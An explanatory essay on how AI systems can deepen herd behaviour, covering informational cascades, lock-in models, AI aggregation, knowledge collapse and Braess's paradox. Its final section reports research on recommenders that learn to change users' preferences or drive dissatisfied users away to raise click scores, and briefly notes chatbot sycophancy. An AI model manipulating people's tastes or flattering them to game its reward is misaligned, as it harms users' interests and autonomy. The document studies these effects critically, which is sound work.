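# AI and herd behaviour: how optimising systems could drive a population into collective harm

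## What herding is and why AI might make it worse

Recommendation engines, search rankings and chatbots learn from what people choose and influence what they choose next. The concern is that by giving people what they collectively choose, such software may speed them towards an outcome that few of them would knowingly choose. This could happen by accident, if the software serves each request well but the combined effect is harmful. It could also happen through steering, where someone openly or covertly moves a whole population's behaviour in a chosen direction.

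Herding happens when many people or machines make the same choice because they are responding to what others chose. An optimising system is software that selects whatever scores highest on a measured target, such as clicks, ratings or profit. The target often represents aggregate preferences, which are many people's choices, ratings or clicks combined into one measure. A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's output changes the behaviour that the system then learns from. A video site creates one when it promotes its most-watched clips, because promotion brings those clips more views, which make the site more likely to promote them again the next day.

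### Three causes of uniform behaviour

People copy. A visitor to a strange town picks the restaurant with customers in it, on the theory that they know something.

People can also act alike because they consult the same source. Commuters who read the same forecast of rain all carry umbrellas, though none of them has looked at anyone else. The forecast is a shared signal, which means a single source that many people consult. Their agreement is not independent evidence, so a street full of umbrellas is no better evidence of rain than the forecast was. An AI model with many users is also a shared signal.

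People also act alike when each gains by doing what the others do. This is why drivers keep to one side of the road, and why depositors can ruin a sound bank. The Nobel Prize's *The laureates explained the central role of banks in financial crises* (2022) describes how such a bank run works, using a model the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published in 1983. A bank lends for long periods but promises depositors their money at any time, so it cannot pay everyone at once. A rumour of mass withdrawals, true or not, gives each depositor a reason to withdraw before the others. The bank then has to sell assets at a loss, and may collapse.

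Only some of this is herding in the strict sense. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) reserve the word for investors who would have decided differently if they had not seen what others did. They call it "spurious herding" when investors all sell shares because interest rates have risen, and they regard this as efficient. They also warn that it may never be possible to tell the two apart from market data. The same problem arises with AI. If thousands of people who use one chatbot sell the same share on the same afternoon, trading records alone will not show whether they copied one another or asked the chatbot the same question.

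The distinction matters because the remedies differ. New public information can break a chain of copying, while people misled by a common source need a second source. In a bank run, both remedies may fail, because even a well-informed depositor should run if they expect the others to. Diamond and Dybvig proposed deposit insurance, which removes the reason to withdraw before everyone else does.

### When copying helps and when it harms

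Copying other people is often sensible because they often know things you don't, but it can help even when they have no extra information. In *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), an economics experiment, participants could see all the evidence that anyone in the group had received, so seeing other people's actions should have added nothing. They still did better when they could see and imitate those actions, possibly because the others had already added up the evidence. But if everybody only imitated, nobody's action would reflect the evidence.

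*Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), describes a more serious case, in which patients waiting for a transplant turn down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue did.

Uniformity is therefore not harmful in itself. A population suffers a collective harm when its members end up worse off, by their own standards, than they would have been under another outcome available to them. Individually reasonable choices can cause this when they carry an externality, a harm to others that the chooser does not take into account. In a bank run, the externality is easy to see because each withdrawal leaves less money for everyone else. The externality in copying is harder to see, and economists did not describe it precisely until the 1990s.

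### The informational cascade, step by step

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagined 100 diners who choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants. They all start out believing that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being better than restaurant B. Each diner also has a private signal, which is evidence the others cannot see, such as a friend's tip. All the signals are equally reliable, and 99 of them favour B. The one diner whose signal favours A happens to choose first, and goes to A.

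The second diner can work out the first diner's signal. That signal cancels her own, so she falls back on general opinion and goes to A. But she would have gone to A whatever her signal was, so the third diner learns nothing about her signal from her choice, and he reasons as she did. All 100 diners eat at A, although their combined evidence makes it practically certain that B is better.

If the second diner had followed her own tip, the third would have learned of it and picked B, and so would everyone after him. Banerjee calls the harm she does to the others by ignoring her tip the "herd externality". He also shows that people who did not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to a rule that stops the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. Their agreement is a fair test of whether herding harms the group, because they are the same people who would herd.

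*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently calculates how often such a process goes wrong. An informational cascade is a sequence of choices in which each newcomer rationally ignores their own evidence and copies those before them. In the simplest version of the model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something, and adopting is as likely to be right as wrong. Each person has a private signal that is correct with probability *p*, sees all the earlier choices but not the signals behind them, and flips a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose that *p* = 0.7 and that adopting is in fact right.

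1. The first person follows her signal. She adopts with probability 70% and rejects with probability 30%.
2. The second person follows his signal if it agrees with her choice and flips a coin if it does not. Both adopt with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15) = 59.5%. Both reject with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 19.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases they split.
3. If the first two adopted, the third person adopts even when her own signal is against it. Two adoptions in a row are about three times as likely when adopting is right as when it is wrong (59.5 to 19.5), while her contrary signal counts only 7 to 3 the other way. On balance adopting still has a 57% chance of being right. Her choice now reveals nothing about her signal, so the fourth person faces the same problem and solves it the same way, as does everyone after.
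4. If the first two split, their signals cancel and the third person starts afresh.

Because a split only restarts the process, the probability that a population settles on the wrong choice is 19.5 / (19.5 + 59.5), or 24.7%. The general formula is (2 − *p*)(1 − *p*) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]. Cascades also form quickly. After ten people, only 0.04% of populations have yet to enter one.

Copying helps the average person a little, since the 24.7% chance of a wrong cascade is lower than the 30% chance of error for someone who ignores everyone else. But people who judge independently make scattered errors, and a majority vote among 101 of them would be right more than 99.9% of the time. A cascade prevents their evidence from being combined, so copying delivers less than a fifth of the improvement that full sharing of signals would bring. It also bunches the mistakes, so that almost everyone is right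 together or wrong together. With weaker signals, even the small gain shrinks. At *p* = 0.55, Bikhchandani and Sharma put the chance of a wrong cascade at 43.4%, against a 45% chance of error for a person alone.

Cascades are fragile. Even a herd of a million people rests on the evidence of the first few, and its members know this, so a public announcement can break it even if the announcement is less informative than one private signal. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues compare this to a car teetering at the edge of a cliff. The fragility allows self-correction, in which a population's choices return towards what its members would choose independently. In the 1992 calculations by Bikhchandani and colleagues for *p* = 0.75, 81% of populations are in the correct cascade by the thousandth person if no public information arrives. An average of one release of information per thousand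 people raises that to 86%, and ten releases raise it to 98%.

The model assumes that people choose once, in a fixed order, between two options. If they could choose by degrees, such as how much to invest rather than just whether to invest, each choice would usually reveal a little of the chooser's evidence, and full cascades would typically not form. Banerjee points out that rewards for originality also weaken herding, though he doubts that anyone could offer them for something like a choice of restaurant.

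### What an AI system adds

The 1992 models describe herding among people, without AI. An AI system could make herding worse because it operates at greater scale and speed, many people rely on it as a single source, and it learns from behaviour it has already influenced.

Scale matters because separate populations make separate mistakes. In the model, some towns adopt and others reject, so comparing towns can expose an error. The separate song markets in the Music Lab experiment likewise produced different hits. If one ranking serves every town, there may be only one cascade, with the same one-in-four chance of error, and an error would affect every town.

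Faster decisions weaken self-correction, which depends on how much new evidence arrives per decision. If a system led ten times as many people to decide before the next piece of news came out, that would be equivalent, in the 1992 figures, to a drop from ten public releases per thousand people to one. The share of populations in the correct cascade at the thousandth person would fall from 98% to 86%. This extrapolates from a stylised model, but the direction of the effect seems hard to dispute. *This One Simple Trick Disrupts Digital Communities* (2018), which simulates groups moving through a space of beliefs, describes the extreme case, a stampede, as a state in which one social reality overrides each individual's own contact with the environment.

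*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds to the 1992 model a single AI label, shown to every user, that marks a news story as real or fake. If the label is at least as accurate as a user's own impression, the first user follows it regardless of her impression. Later users can't learn her impression from her judgment, so they follow the label too. No one's private evidence ever enters the record, and the crowd is right exactly when the AI is right.

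An AI that is more accurate than any one person can therefore make the crowd wrong more often. If people's own impressions are 70% accurate and everyone gets the same 72% accurate AI, the crowd ends up wrong 28% of the time, compared with 24.7% when people had no AI and copied one another. Bikhchandani and colleagues make the general point in their 2021 survey that a slightly better public signal can leave people worse off, because they stop using their own evidence sooner. In this example, the AI has to be right more than 75.3% of the time to improve on the unaided crowd. Many systems may well be that accurate, and a highly accurate one would do a great deal of good.

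However, its remaining mistakes would be harder to undo. Lu and colleagues find that when users treat the label as weaker evidence than their own impressions, a crowd whose impressions are 70% accurate overturns a wrong label 62% of the time but also abandons a right one 11% of the time. When users treat the label as the stronger evidence, they always keep it, whether it is right or wrong. Strong enough public evidence could still change their minds, so this falls short of lock-in, a state in which a belief dominates a population and new evidence no longer dislodges it.

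Real users defer to AI less than the model's perfect reasoners do. Lu and colleagues fitted their model to data from an earlier experiment in which people judged news stories in sequence, some with an AI label. The AI was right 75% of the time and people on their own barely more than half the time, so a perfect reasoner would have followed the label every time. The average participant gave the label about half the weight of their own impression, but still as much as the judgments of three to six earlier participants. A minority trusted the label over their own impression, and these are the people who could start a cascade.

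Chatbots tailor their answers and tend to agree with whoever is asking, which researchers call sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that sycophancy pushes people's choices apart, but that AI advice on balance made them converge. Part of the reason seems to be that the advice contained real information, so some of the convergence may be people getting closer to the right answer.

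The remaining risk is that a system learns from behaviour it has influenced and treats agreement it caused as independent evidence. Suppose ten people in a row endorse a story after seeing the same AI label, where the AI is 85% accurate and people's own impressions are 70% accurate. An observer who takes them for ten independent witnesses will put the odds that the story is true at nearly 4,800 to 1. The only real evidence is the label, which supports odds of about 5.7 to 1. Each further endorsement makes the observer more confident without adding evidence. A system that trained on those endorsements without discounting its own influence would make the same mistake and pass the inflated confidence on to the next users. Lu and colleagues' model leaves out this step, because its label never changes. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) does include feedback, in a model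 of how far people rely on AI and whether they check its output. In that model, a feedback loop turns a system otherwise governed by its environment into one that can cascade.

The loop can also include a preference shift, which is a change in what people want caused by the system serving them. A music service that plays mostly one style may teach its listeners to like that style, and its data would then show that they are getting what they want.

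## Mathematical models of a population that learns from an AI trained on it

Unlike the fixed label in Lu and colleagues' model, a real chatbot changes as its developers retrain it, partly on text and ratings from people who already use it. Several recent models describe how an AI affects what a population learns, and in two of them the AI also learns from the people it advises. Their results differ, largely because they make different assumptions about how well people understand where the AI's answers come from.

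### Feedback that freezes early errors

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models *N* agents, an AI and its *N* − 1 users, who are all trying to estimate the same unknown number. In every round, each agent takes a new noisy but unbiased measurement. The users do not talk to one another. They tell the AI their estimates and how confident they are, the AI combines these reports and broadcasts the result, and each user combines the broadcast with her own measurements.

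The model expresses confidence as precision, which is one divided by the variance of a belief. Precision works like a count of measurements, since two independent measurements give twice the precision of one. The trust matrix **W** records how much of one another's confidence the agents accept. If an entry is 0, the agent in that row ignores the agent in that column. If it is 1, the agent accepts the other's stated precision in full. In the chatbot case, the AI trusts each user to the degree λ₁, each user trusts the AI to the degree λ₂, and every other entry is zero. Let *p* stand for the precision that agents get from their own measurements and *q* for the precision of their overall beliefs. The update rule is then

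*q*(*t* + 1) = *p*(*t* + 1) + **W** *q*(*t*)

and each agent's new belief is an average of its own measurements and the beliefs it has heard, weighted by these precisions.

Adding precisions in this way is correct if the reports are independent, but here they are not, because the AI's broadcast already contains what the user told it. She counts that information as new evidence, and the AI then makes the same mistake with her next report.

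The effect depends on how strongly confidence echoes. Suppose every user becomes one unit more confident. The AI adds up their reports and gains (*N* − 1)λ₁ units. Each user accepts a fraction λ₂ of that, so two rounds later she has gained another (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ units from an echo of what the users already believed. If this number is below 1, the echo dies away and everyone's belief converges to the truth. If it is above 1, each echo is bigger than the last, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the probability of converging to the truth is zero. The threshold is therefore

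(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1.

With 100 users and one AI (*N* = 101), λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.1 is exactly enough to reach the lock-in threshold, even though the users and the AI each discount the information they receive by 90%.

Above the threshold, confidence grows exponentially while the real evidence grows only linearly. If trust is 0.2 in each direction, the echo quadruples every two rounds, so confidence roughly doubles each round. After ten rounds, each user is as confident as 1,019 measurements would justify, which is close to the 1,010 that the whole group has taken. After twenty rounds, each user is as confident as a million measurements would justify, but the group has taken only 2,020. A user's own twenty measurements are then about one fifty-thousandth of the weight in her belief, so further evidence hardly moves it. Three quarters of the weight in everyone's final belief comes from the first two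 rounds.

Qiu and colleagues describe this as certain lock-in to a false belief, but "false" here means only "not exactly right". In the example, the frozen estimate is at least as accurate as the average of 135 independent measurements, which a user working alone would need 135 rounds to collect. It is this accurate because even the early rounds pool readings from a hundred people. The group does lose the benefit of everything it measures later. If it had pooled its measurements without double counting, its estimate would have been more accurate than the frozen one by the second round and would have kept improving.

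An early mistake that everyone shares would be much worse. If all the measurements in the first two rounds were off by the same amount, three quarters of that error would stay in everyone's belief permanently, even if every later measurement were sound.

The printed theorem contains a slip in its formula, which has the private mean (the average of an agent's own measurements) failing to converge to the truth. An average of unbiased, independent measurements always converges to the truth as their number grows. The proof deals with the aggregate belief, which also includes what the agent has heard from others, and the theorem must be about that belief too.

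The weakest assumption is that people never notice they are counting evidence twice. A user who understood the loop would update only on what was new in each broadcast. Qiu and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that users often see chatbots as objective third parties, and that developers treat user feedback as if the model had not influenced it. They also extend the result to cases where trust differs between users and changes slowly over time. The extension still requires the echo to stay above the threshold, so it does not cover users who become suspicious and stop listening.

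The threshold is easy to reach in a large population only if the AI treats each additional user as additional evidence. If the AI instead averages its users and treats the average as one opinion, λ₁ is 1/(*N* − 1) and population size cancels out. Lock-in would then require users to give the AI's reports more than full weight. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to scale down their trust as a group grows, and that a poll of 5 million people may sway a reader less than a conversation with five friends. They do not estimate either trust parameter for a real chatbot, though they look for indirect signs of the loop in chat logs. Their model also leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI learns from sources other than people, both of which would pull beliefs back towards the truth.

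### An AI that changes whose opinion counts

In Qiu and colleagues' model, all the users are alike. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a population divided into groups whose members listen mostly to each other. Each person starts with one private signal about an unknown number and receives no further evidence. People then repeatedly replace their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of those they listen to, a process called DeGroot learning after the statistician who proposed it in 1974.

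The AI aggregator is a system that trains on the population's beliefs and reports a summary back to it. Two equations describe the process:

*a*(*t* + 1) = ρ *a*(*t*) + (1 − ρ) Σ αᵢ *p*ᵢ(*t*)

*p*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − βᵢ) Σ *T*ᵢⱼ *p*ⱼ(*t*) + βᵢ *a*(*t*)

In the first, *a* is the AI's output and *p*ᵢ is person *i*'s belief. The training weight αᵢ is person *i*'s share of the AI's training data, and ρ is the share of its previous output that the AI keeps at each step, so the AI updates slowly when ρ is high. In the second, *T*ᵢⱼ is the weight person *i* gives to person *j*, and βᵢ is how much person *i* relies on the AI.

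Under mild conditions, everyone ends up with the same belief. The learning gap is the distance between that consensus and the plain average of everyone's original signals, which is the best estimate when all signals are equally reliable. A gap arises when some people's signals influence the consensus more than others' do.

Consider a majority that makes up 70% of a population. Its members give 90% of their attention to one another and 10% to the minority, while the minority gives 40% to the majority and 60% to itself:

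*T* = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.4, 0.6]]

Without AI, the majority's signals have 80% of the influence on the final consensus, compared with a fair share of 70%. If everyone relies on an AI to the degree β = 0.2, the paper's formula for the consensus gives the following results.

| AI's training data (majority/minority) | Majority's influence, ρ = 0.5 | Majority's influence, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.80 | 0.80 |
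| 90% / 10% | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 70% / 30% | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Training on too much majority opinion makes the distortion worse, but even a representative 70/30 mix removes only about two fifths of it when ρ = 0.5. By the time the AI retrains, the minority's beliefs have shifted towards the majority's, so a representative sample of people gives too much weight to the majority's original evidence. To reduce the majority's influence to 70%, the AI would have to take only about 55% of its training data from the majority.

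Slower updating strengthens the effect of the training weights, whether they are good or bad. The AI's first output summarises people's opinions before they talked to one another, and an AI that updates slowly retains more of those initial opinions.

A designer who knew the network could calculate good training weights, but real designers do not know exactly who listens to whom or how much each group relies on the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore look for weights that would narrow the learning gap across a whole range of networks and every possible level of reliance. Some weights pass this test when ρ, the share of its output that the AI keeps at each step, is above a threshold, but essentially none do when it is below. They prove that the threshold is at least one half, so an AI that replaces more than half of its output at each step fails with essentially any weights.

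Favouring the minority in the training data does not reliably help either. When people rely little on the AI, it helps only at intermediate levels of segregation. It overcorrects if the groups mix freely, and if they hardly mix, the minority has too little contact with the majority for the AI's errors to be corrected. Favouring the majority always does harm once the majority's share of the training data passes a threshold, which is about 84.5% by the formula for a 70% majority.

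The speed limit is a demanding test, so it does not show that fast-updating AI usually does harm. For a 70% majority, the theorem requires a range of networks that includes some where two people from the same group are more than 46 times as likely to be in contact as two people from different groups. The same training weights must also work whether people ignore the AI or follow it almost completely. Acemoglu and colleagues note that their bounds on segregation are sufficient rather than necessary. Even so, a designer who roughly knows the network might find weights that work well at speeds the theorem rules out.

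A learning gap does little harm among 1,000 people whose signals are independent, unbiased and equally reliable. The average signal in either group is already close to the truth, so it makes little difference which group has more influence. Raising the majority's share of influence from 70% to 84% increases the typical error of the consensus by less than 5%. The distortion becomes serious when the groups' evidence differs systematically, for instance because the minority has seen something that the majority has not.

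Acemoglu and colleagues address that case by comparing one global aggregator with several local ones. Suppose the majority has first-hand evidence only about topic 1 and the minority only about topic 2. The correct answer to each is 1, and people start with a belief of 0 on the topic they know nothing about. Without AI, the population in the example above reaches 0.80 on topic 1 and 0.20 on topic 2. With a global aggregator trained on the 70/30 mix and ρ = 0.5, it reaches 0.76 and 0.24. The same influence weights apply to both topics, so the two numbers always sum to 1. A global aggregator can therefore improve one answer only by worsening the other. If each topic has its own aggregator, trained only on the group that has the evidence, the population reaches 0.88 and 0.52.

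Acemoglu and colleagues prove that local aggregators improve learning on both topics compared with having no aggregator, and that replacing them with a global one worsens learning on at least one topic. Their assumptions come close to guaranteeing this. Each local aggregator trains only on the group that has the evidence, so someone must already know which group that is. The model also treats ignorance as a definite belief of 0, which lowers the consensus, so shifting influence to the informed group is almost certain to help. A real specialist system could instead train on a community whose members are all wrong in the same way.

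The model's most important limitation is that no new evidence arrives after the start. The population therefore cannot correct its errors with or without AI, so the model cannot show whether an AI would delay correction.

### When a more accurate AI leads more crowds astray

The people in both of these models are naive about where their information comes from. *AI in Information Cascades*, a set of slides by Wang (2026), instead models financial analysts who reason perfectly. They decide in turn whether to recommend a stock, as in the 1992 cascade model. A fixed share of them use the same AI and see its signal, which never changes. Each of the others has their own private signal. Everyone can see what earlier analysts recommended, but not which of them used the AI.

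Sharing a signal has two opposing effects. Analysts who share one tend to make the same recommendation, which makes a run of identical choices more likely. But later analysts know this, so they treat such a run as weaker evidence and may give more weight to their own signals. Wang calls these the echo-herding and echo-discount effects.

If the AI is less accurate than the analysts' own signals, its users soon start following the crowd, and nobody else learns the AI's signal. When more than half the analysts use such an AI, wrong cascades become more common than without it. When only a few do, the result depends on how people choose when the evidence is evenly balanced. If they flip a coin, a little AI use reduces wrong cascades because it delays the moment when everyone starts copying. If they follow their own signal, any AI use makes wrong cascades more common.

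Suppose the AI is more accurate than the analysts, whose own signals are right 70% of the time, and the first analyst recommends buying. She may have used the AI, so her choice is slightly better evidence than an ordinary private signal. Every later analyst without AI therefore copies her. Only an AI user can break the run, and will do so if the AI's signal is to sell. Everyone can then work out the AI's signal, and that the first analyst did not use the AI and had a private signal to buy.

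Later analysts will now follow the AI whatever their own signals say only if its signal outweighs two private signals, hers and their own. If private signals are 70% accurate, the AI must be right more than 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) of the time, or 84.5%. Above that level, the crowd is wrong exactly when the AI is wrong, however few people use it. If only one analyst in a hundred uses the AI, the crowd takes longer to settle on its answer.

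When the AI's accuracy is just below 84.5%, its signal is not decisive, so analysts go back to using their own signals for a while, which corrects some of the AI's mistakes. A small improvement that takes the AI past this threshold ends those corrections. In Wang's example, where 10% of analysts use the AI, crossing the threshold raises the probability of a wrong cascade by 3.8 percentage points, from about 11.7% to 15.5%. The AI's accuracy has to reach about 88.3% before the crowd does as well as it did before the improvement. The probability also jumps by 2.9 points at a lower level of accuracy.

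The crowd can still do better with the AI than without it. The 15.5% figure is well below the 24.7% in the 1992 model, where people flip a coin to break ties. If they break ties by following their own signal instead, the figure without AI is also 15.5%, so an AI that has just crossed the threshold brings no benefit. In either case, a much more accurate AI would help. But in Wang's model, making the AI more accurate does not always improve the crowd's judgment.

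A real population would probably not show such exact jumps. They arise because every private signal is equally strong and there are only two possible choices. If some people had better evidence than others, people would stop using their own evidence at different points, and the jumps would probably smooth out into a slope, which might or might not still turn upwards.

Wang's analysts also know how accurate the AI is and how many people use it, and they track every possible combination of the truth and the AI's signal. The participants whose data Lu and colleagues analysed fell well short of this. In Lu and colleagues' simulations, relying too much on a weak AI did more damage than relying too little on a strong one.

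### When good advice discourages learning

In the models so far, people get private evidence without effort. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) examines what happens when they have to work for it. In this model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about the patient and also adds a little to what the profession knows. She benefits from treating her patient well, but most of the benefit of the general knowledge goes to others, which economists call a positive externality.

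An AI that gives good advice about the particular case reduces her reason to make the effort, and the contribution to general knowledge disappears along with it. In simplified notation, the stock of general knowledge *X* changes from one period to the next according to

1/*X*(*t* + 1) = 1/[*X*(*t*) + *E*(*t*)] + *D*

where *E* is the new general knowledge that everyone's effort produces and *D* is the rate at which the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. Effort rises with *X*, because it pays more to study a case when one has the general knowledge to interpret it. It falls as the AI gets more accurate.

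Acemoglu and colleagues find that knowledge can collapse only if the elasticity of effort is above 4, meaning that a 1% fall in the reward for extra effort reduces effort by more than about 4%. In that case, a community with too little general knowledge moves towards having none, because low knowledge discourages effort and low effort reduces knowledge further. A more accurate AI raises the minimum general knowledge that a community needs to avoid this. Past a certain level of accuracy, the community loses its general knowledge however much it starts with.

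Below an elasticity of 4 there is no such trap, but a more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, and beyond some level of accuracy this loss outweighs the benefit of better advice. More effective sharing of what people learn always helps in this model, but the AI accuracy a community can withstand rises only with the logarithm of the number of people who share.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that nobody has measured this elasticity. They expect it to vary widely between fields, since doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect and will not stop learning just because a machine answers well. They also reject the baseline assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, citing the protein structures predicted by Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. The second objection seems clearly right for some areas of science. If AI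 contributes enough, general knowledge can grow even as people put in less effort.

There is some evidence for the mechanism. Kallel and El Louadi cite a finding by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release. But programmers may have moved the same discussions to private channels, and they could use the time saved on routine questions to work on harder problems that produce more general knowledge.

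Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model leaves out experienced people who maintain and pass on knowledge for its own sake or for the people who depend on them. Their work does not rely on the private reward that AI takes away, so the stock of knowledge could never fall to zero. This is a good reason to doubt total collapse, but a weaker reason to doubt serious decline. When Acemoglu and colleagues add AI-generated data as a source of knowledge that does not depend on human effort, the collapsed state still exists but retains some knowledge. Similarly, a community with a few dedicated experts might keep some knowledge but remain stuck at a low level.

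### Where the models agree and what they leave open

In each of these models, an AI can give good advice to every person who consults it and still leave the population less well informed than it could be. The common cause is a loss of independent evidence, which people may give too little weight, keep to themselves or stop gathering. The accuracy of an AI's individual answers is therefore not enough to predict its effect on a population.

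The models differ on what would make matters worse. In Qiu and colleagues' model, a larger population makes lock-in more likely, at least if the AI treats each user as an independent source of evidence. In the knowledge-collapse model, a larger community of people who share what they learn protects against collapse. Retraining less often can help in the aggregator model, but it would only delay lock-in in Qiu and colleagues' model, where the threshold depends only on trust and the number of users.

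None of the models can show whether a real population is near one of these thresholds. That would require estimates of how much users and chatbots trust each other, how much of an AI's old output carries over when developers retrain it, and how people's effort responds to good advice. A "round" also has no fixed length, so the equations cannot show whether lock-in would take months or generations.

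The AI systems in these models are also simpler than many real ones. They report a signal or a summary of what people believe, and do not choose what to show people in order to win clicks or approval. The main measure of the result is how close people get to a correct answer, so the models offer little insight into tastes and values, where there may be no correct answer.

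## Why serving everyone's preferences can leave everyone worse off

In the models of AI and learning, harm means ending up far from the right answer. But a system can also harm people who make no mistakes and who each get what they ask for. This can happen when one person's choice leaves others worse off, when the system changes what people want, or when it combines their preferences without accounting for how much each person has at stake.

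### A free shortcut that slows everyone down

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can make every journey slower. In a standard example, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either town A or town B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes *T*/100 minutes, where *T* is the number of drivers on it. The roads from A to End and from Start to B are wide and always take 45 minutes.

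The drivers split evenly between the two routes. With 2,000 on each, every journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes, and no driver can save time by switching.

The city then opens a shortcut from A to B that takes no time. The first driver to try it uses both narrow roads and arrives in about 40 minutes. Others follow, and the narrow roads fill up. Once all 4,000 drivers take the shortcut, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and the journey takes 80. An old route would now take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so nobody switches back. A navigation app that offered each driver the fastest route would correctly recommend the shortcut to all 4,000.

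The cause is an externality. A driver who gave up the shortcut would lose 5 minutes, but taking her car off a narrow road would save the other 3,999 drivers a combined 40 minutes or so. She has no reason to count that saving, and an app that ranks routes by her travel time does not count it either.

Nobody in this example copies anyone, and better information would not help, because the drivers already know exactly how long every route takes.

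Closing the shortcut would bring everyone back to 65 minutes. A central controller could do slightly better by leaving it open, sending 500 drivers over it and dividing the other 3,500 between the old routes, which would cut the average journey to 64.7 minutes. But the 500 would take 45 minutes and everyone else 67.5, so most drivers would have a reason to ignore their instructions. A conference abstract from AAAS (2011), the American scientific society, calls this kind of central routing "system-optimized" and contrasts it with "user-optimized" routing, in which each traveller minimises her own costs. An app company that tried system-optimized routing would probably lose customers to a rival that offered everyone the fastest route.

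Some real cases look like Braess's paradox. Traffic in Seoul sped up after the city removed an expressway, and congestion eased in Manhattan when New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990. Neither case is conclusive, because some people may have stopped driving. For example, after a fire destroyed a bridge in Rouen in 2012, drivers used the other bridges more, but the total number of crossings fell. If travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, a new road can lengthen the average journey by at most a third. Measurements are needed to show how far navigation apps cause such losses on real roads.

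### When the system changes what people want

The drivers' preferences stay fixed, but a recommender can change what a user likes. Suppose it must choose one of two items to show a user ten times. Item A earns an average of 0.6 clicks per view. Item B earns only 0.5 on the first view, but seeing it changes the user's taste, and each later view earns 0.9. Over ten views, A earns 6 clicks and B earns 0.5 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.6. A system that counts only the next click will choose A, while one that counts clicks over two or more views will choose B.

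Choosing B is right by the user's new taste but wrong by her original one. Under her original taste, ten views of B at 0.5 each would be worth 5, compared with 6 for A. The clicks are the same whether B is a difficult composer she learns to love or a betting game.

A training procedure that favours whatever led to more clicks later is enough for a recommender to end up choosing B, even without a plan or any concept of taste. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system can predict clicks more accurately either by modelling its users better or by making them easier to predict. It can do the latter by changing individuals' interests or by driving some people away. Losing people can make a service look better without helping anyone. If half the users click on 90% of what they see and the other half on 30%, the average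 is 60%, and it rises to 90% once the dissatisfied half has left.

Training a system only for immediate reward is meant to remove its incentive to change people, but the system can still learn to give up immediate reward for later gains. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which one action earns an extra half point now but loses a full point in the next round. A learner trained only on the present round should take the half point every time, and with a basic training method it almost always did. They then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner side by side and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. Many learners then gave up the half point, although the reward was the same. Those that gave it up avoided the one-point loss in the next round, so they scored well and the procedure copied them. Learners trained with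 Q-learning, a common method, sometimes gave up the half point even without population-based training.

In a simulated news service, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and by more. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically collapsed to a single type of reader.

In this simulation, Krueger and colleagues made every article shown increase the reader's interest in its topic, so the result isn't evidence that real readers change this way. It does show that a new training procedure can make a system change its users more, even if its target stays the same. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that people may see little sign of it in weaker systems. A company runs a similar selection when it tries several versions of a recommender for a month and keeps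 the one with the most clicks.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that making such a system maximise something other than clicks may not be enough. The usual theory gives each person one fixed reward function, a rule that scores what the AI does. In the paper's model, this function depends on the person's "cognitive state", meaning their preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the AI can alter.

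In one of their examples, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his current standards, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each further one scores +100. If a system adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment, the total is zero after two steps and positive from the third. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible reward functions and cannot return to the first after changing to the second. If the system can satisfy the changed person better on average than the original one, any strategy that is optimal over a long enough period will cause the change. Items A and B meet this condition because 0.9 is more than 0.6.

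Holding the system to a person's original wishes does not solve the problem. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one and convert him back if he drifts away. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate a poet's life. A system that serves his ambition will push him into that life and keep him there.

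Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what it could mean to serve someone whose preferences can change, and find a flaw in each.

| What the system maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, as the person then judges it | It pays to convert Bob |
| Satisfaction as the person judges it at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so influence pays even more |
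| Satisfaction by the person's original preferences | It can lock those preferences in, or make the poet miserable |
| Satisfaction by the preferences the person would have developed without the system | It gives up on helping people improve on those preferences, and can still influence them badly |
| Satisfaction at each moment, with a ban on altering how preferences develop | Doing nothing is often the only option left |
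| Satisfaction from the next step only | It can reward clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Satisfaction by one set of preferences designated as correct | Someone has to choose that set, and pursuing it can still change the person |
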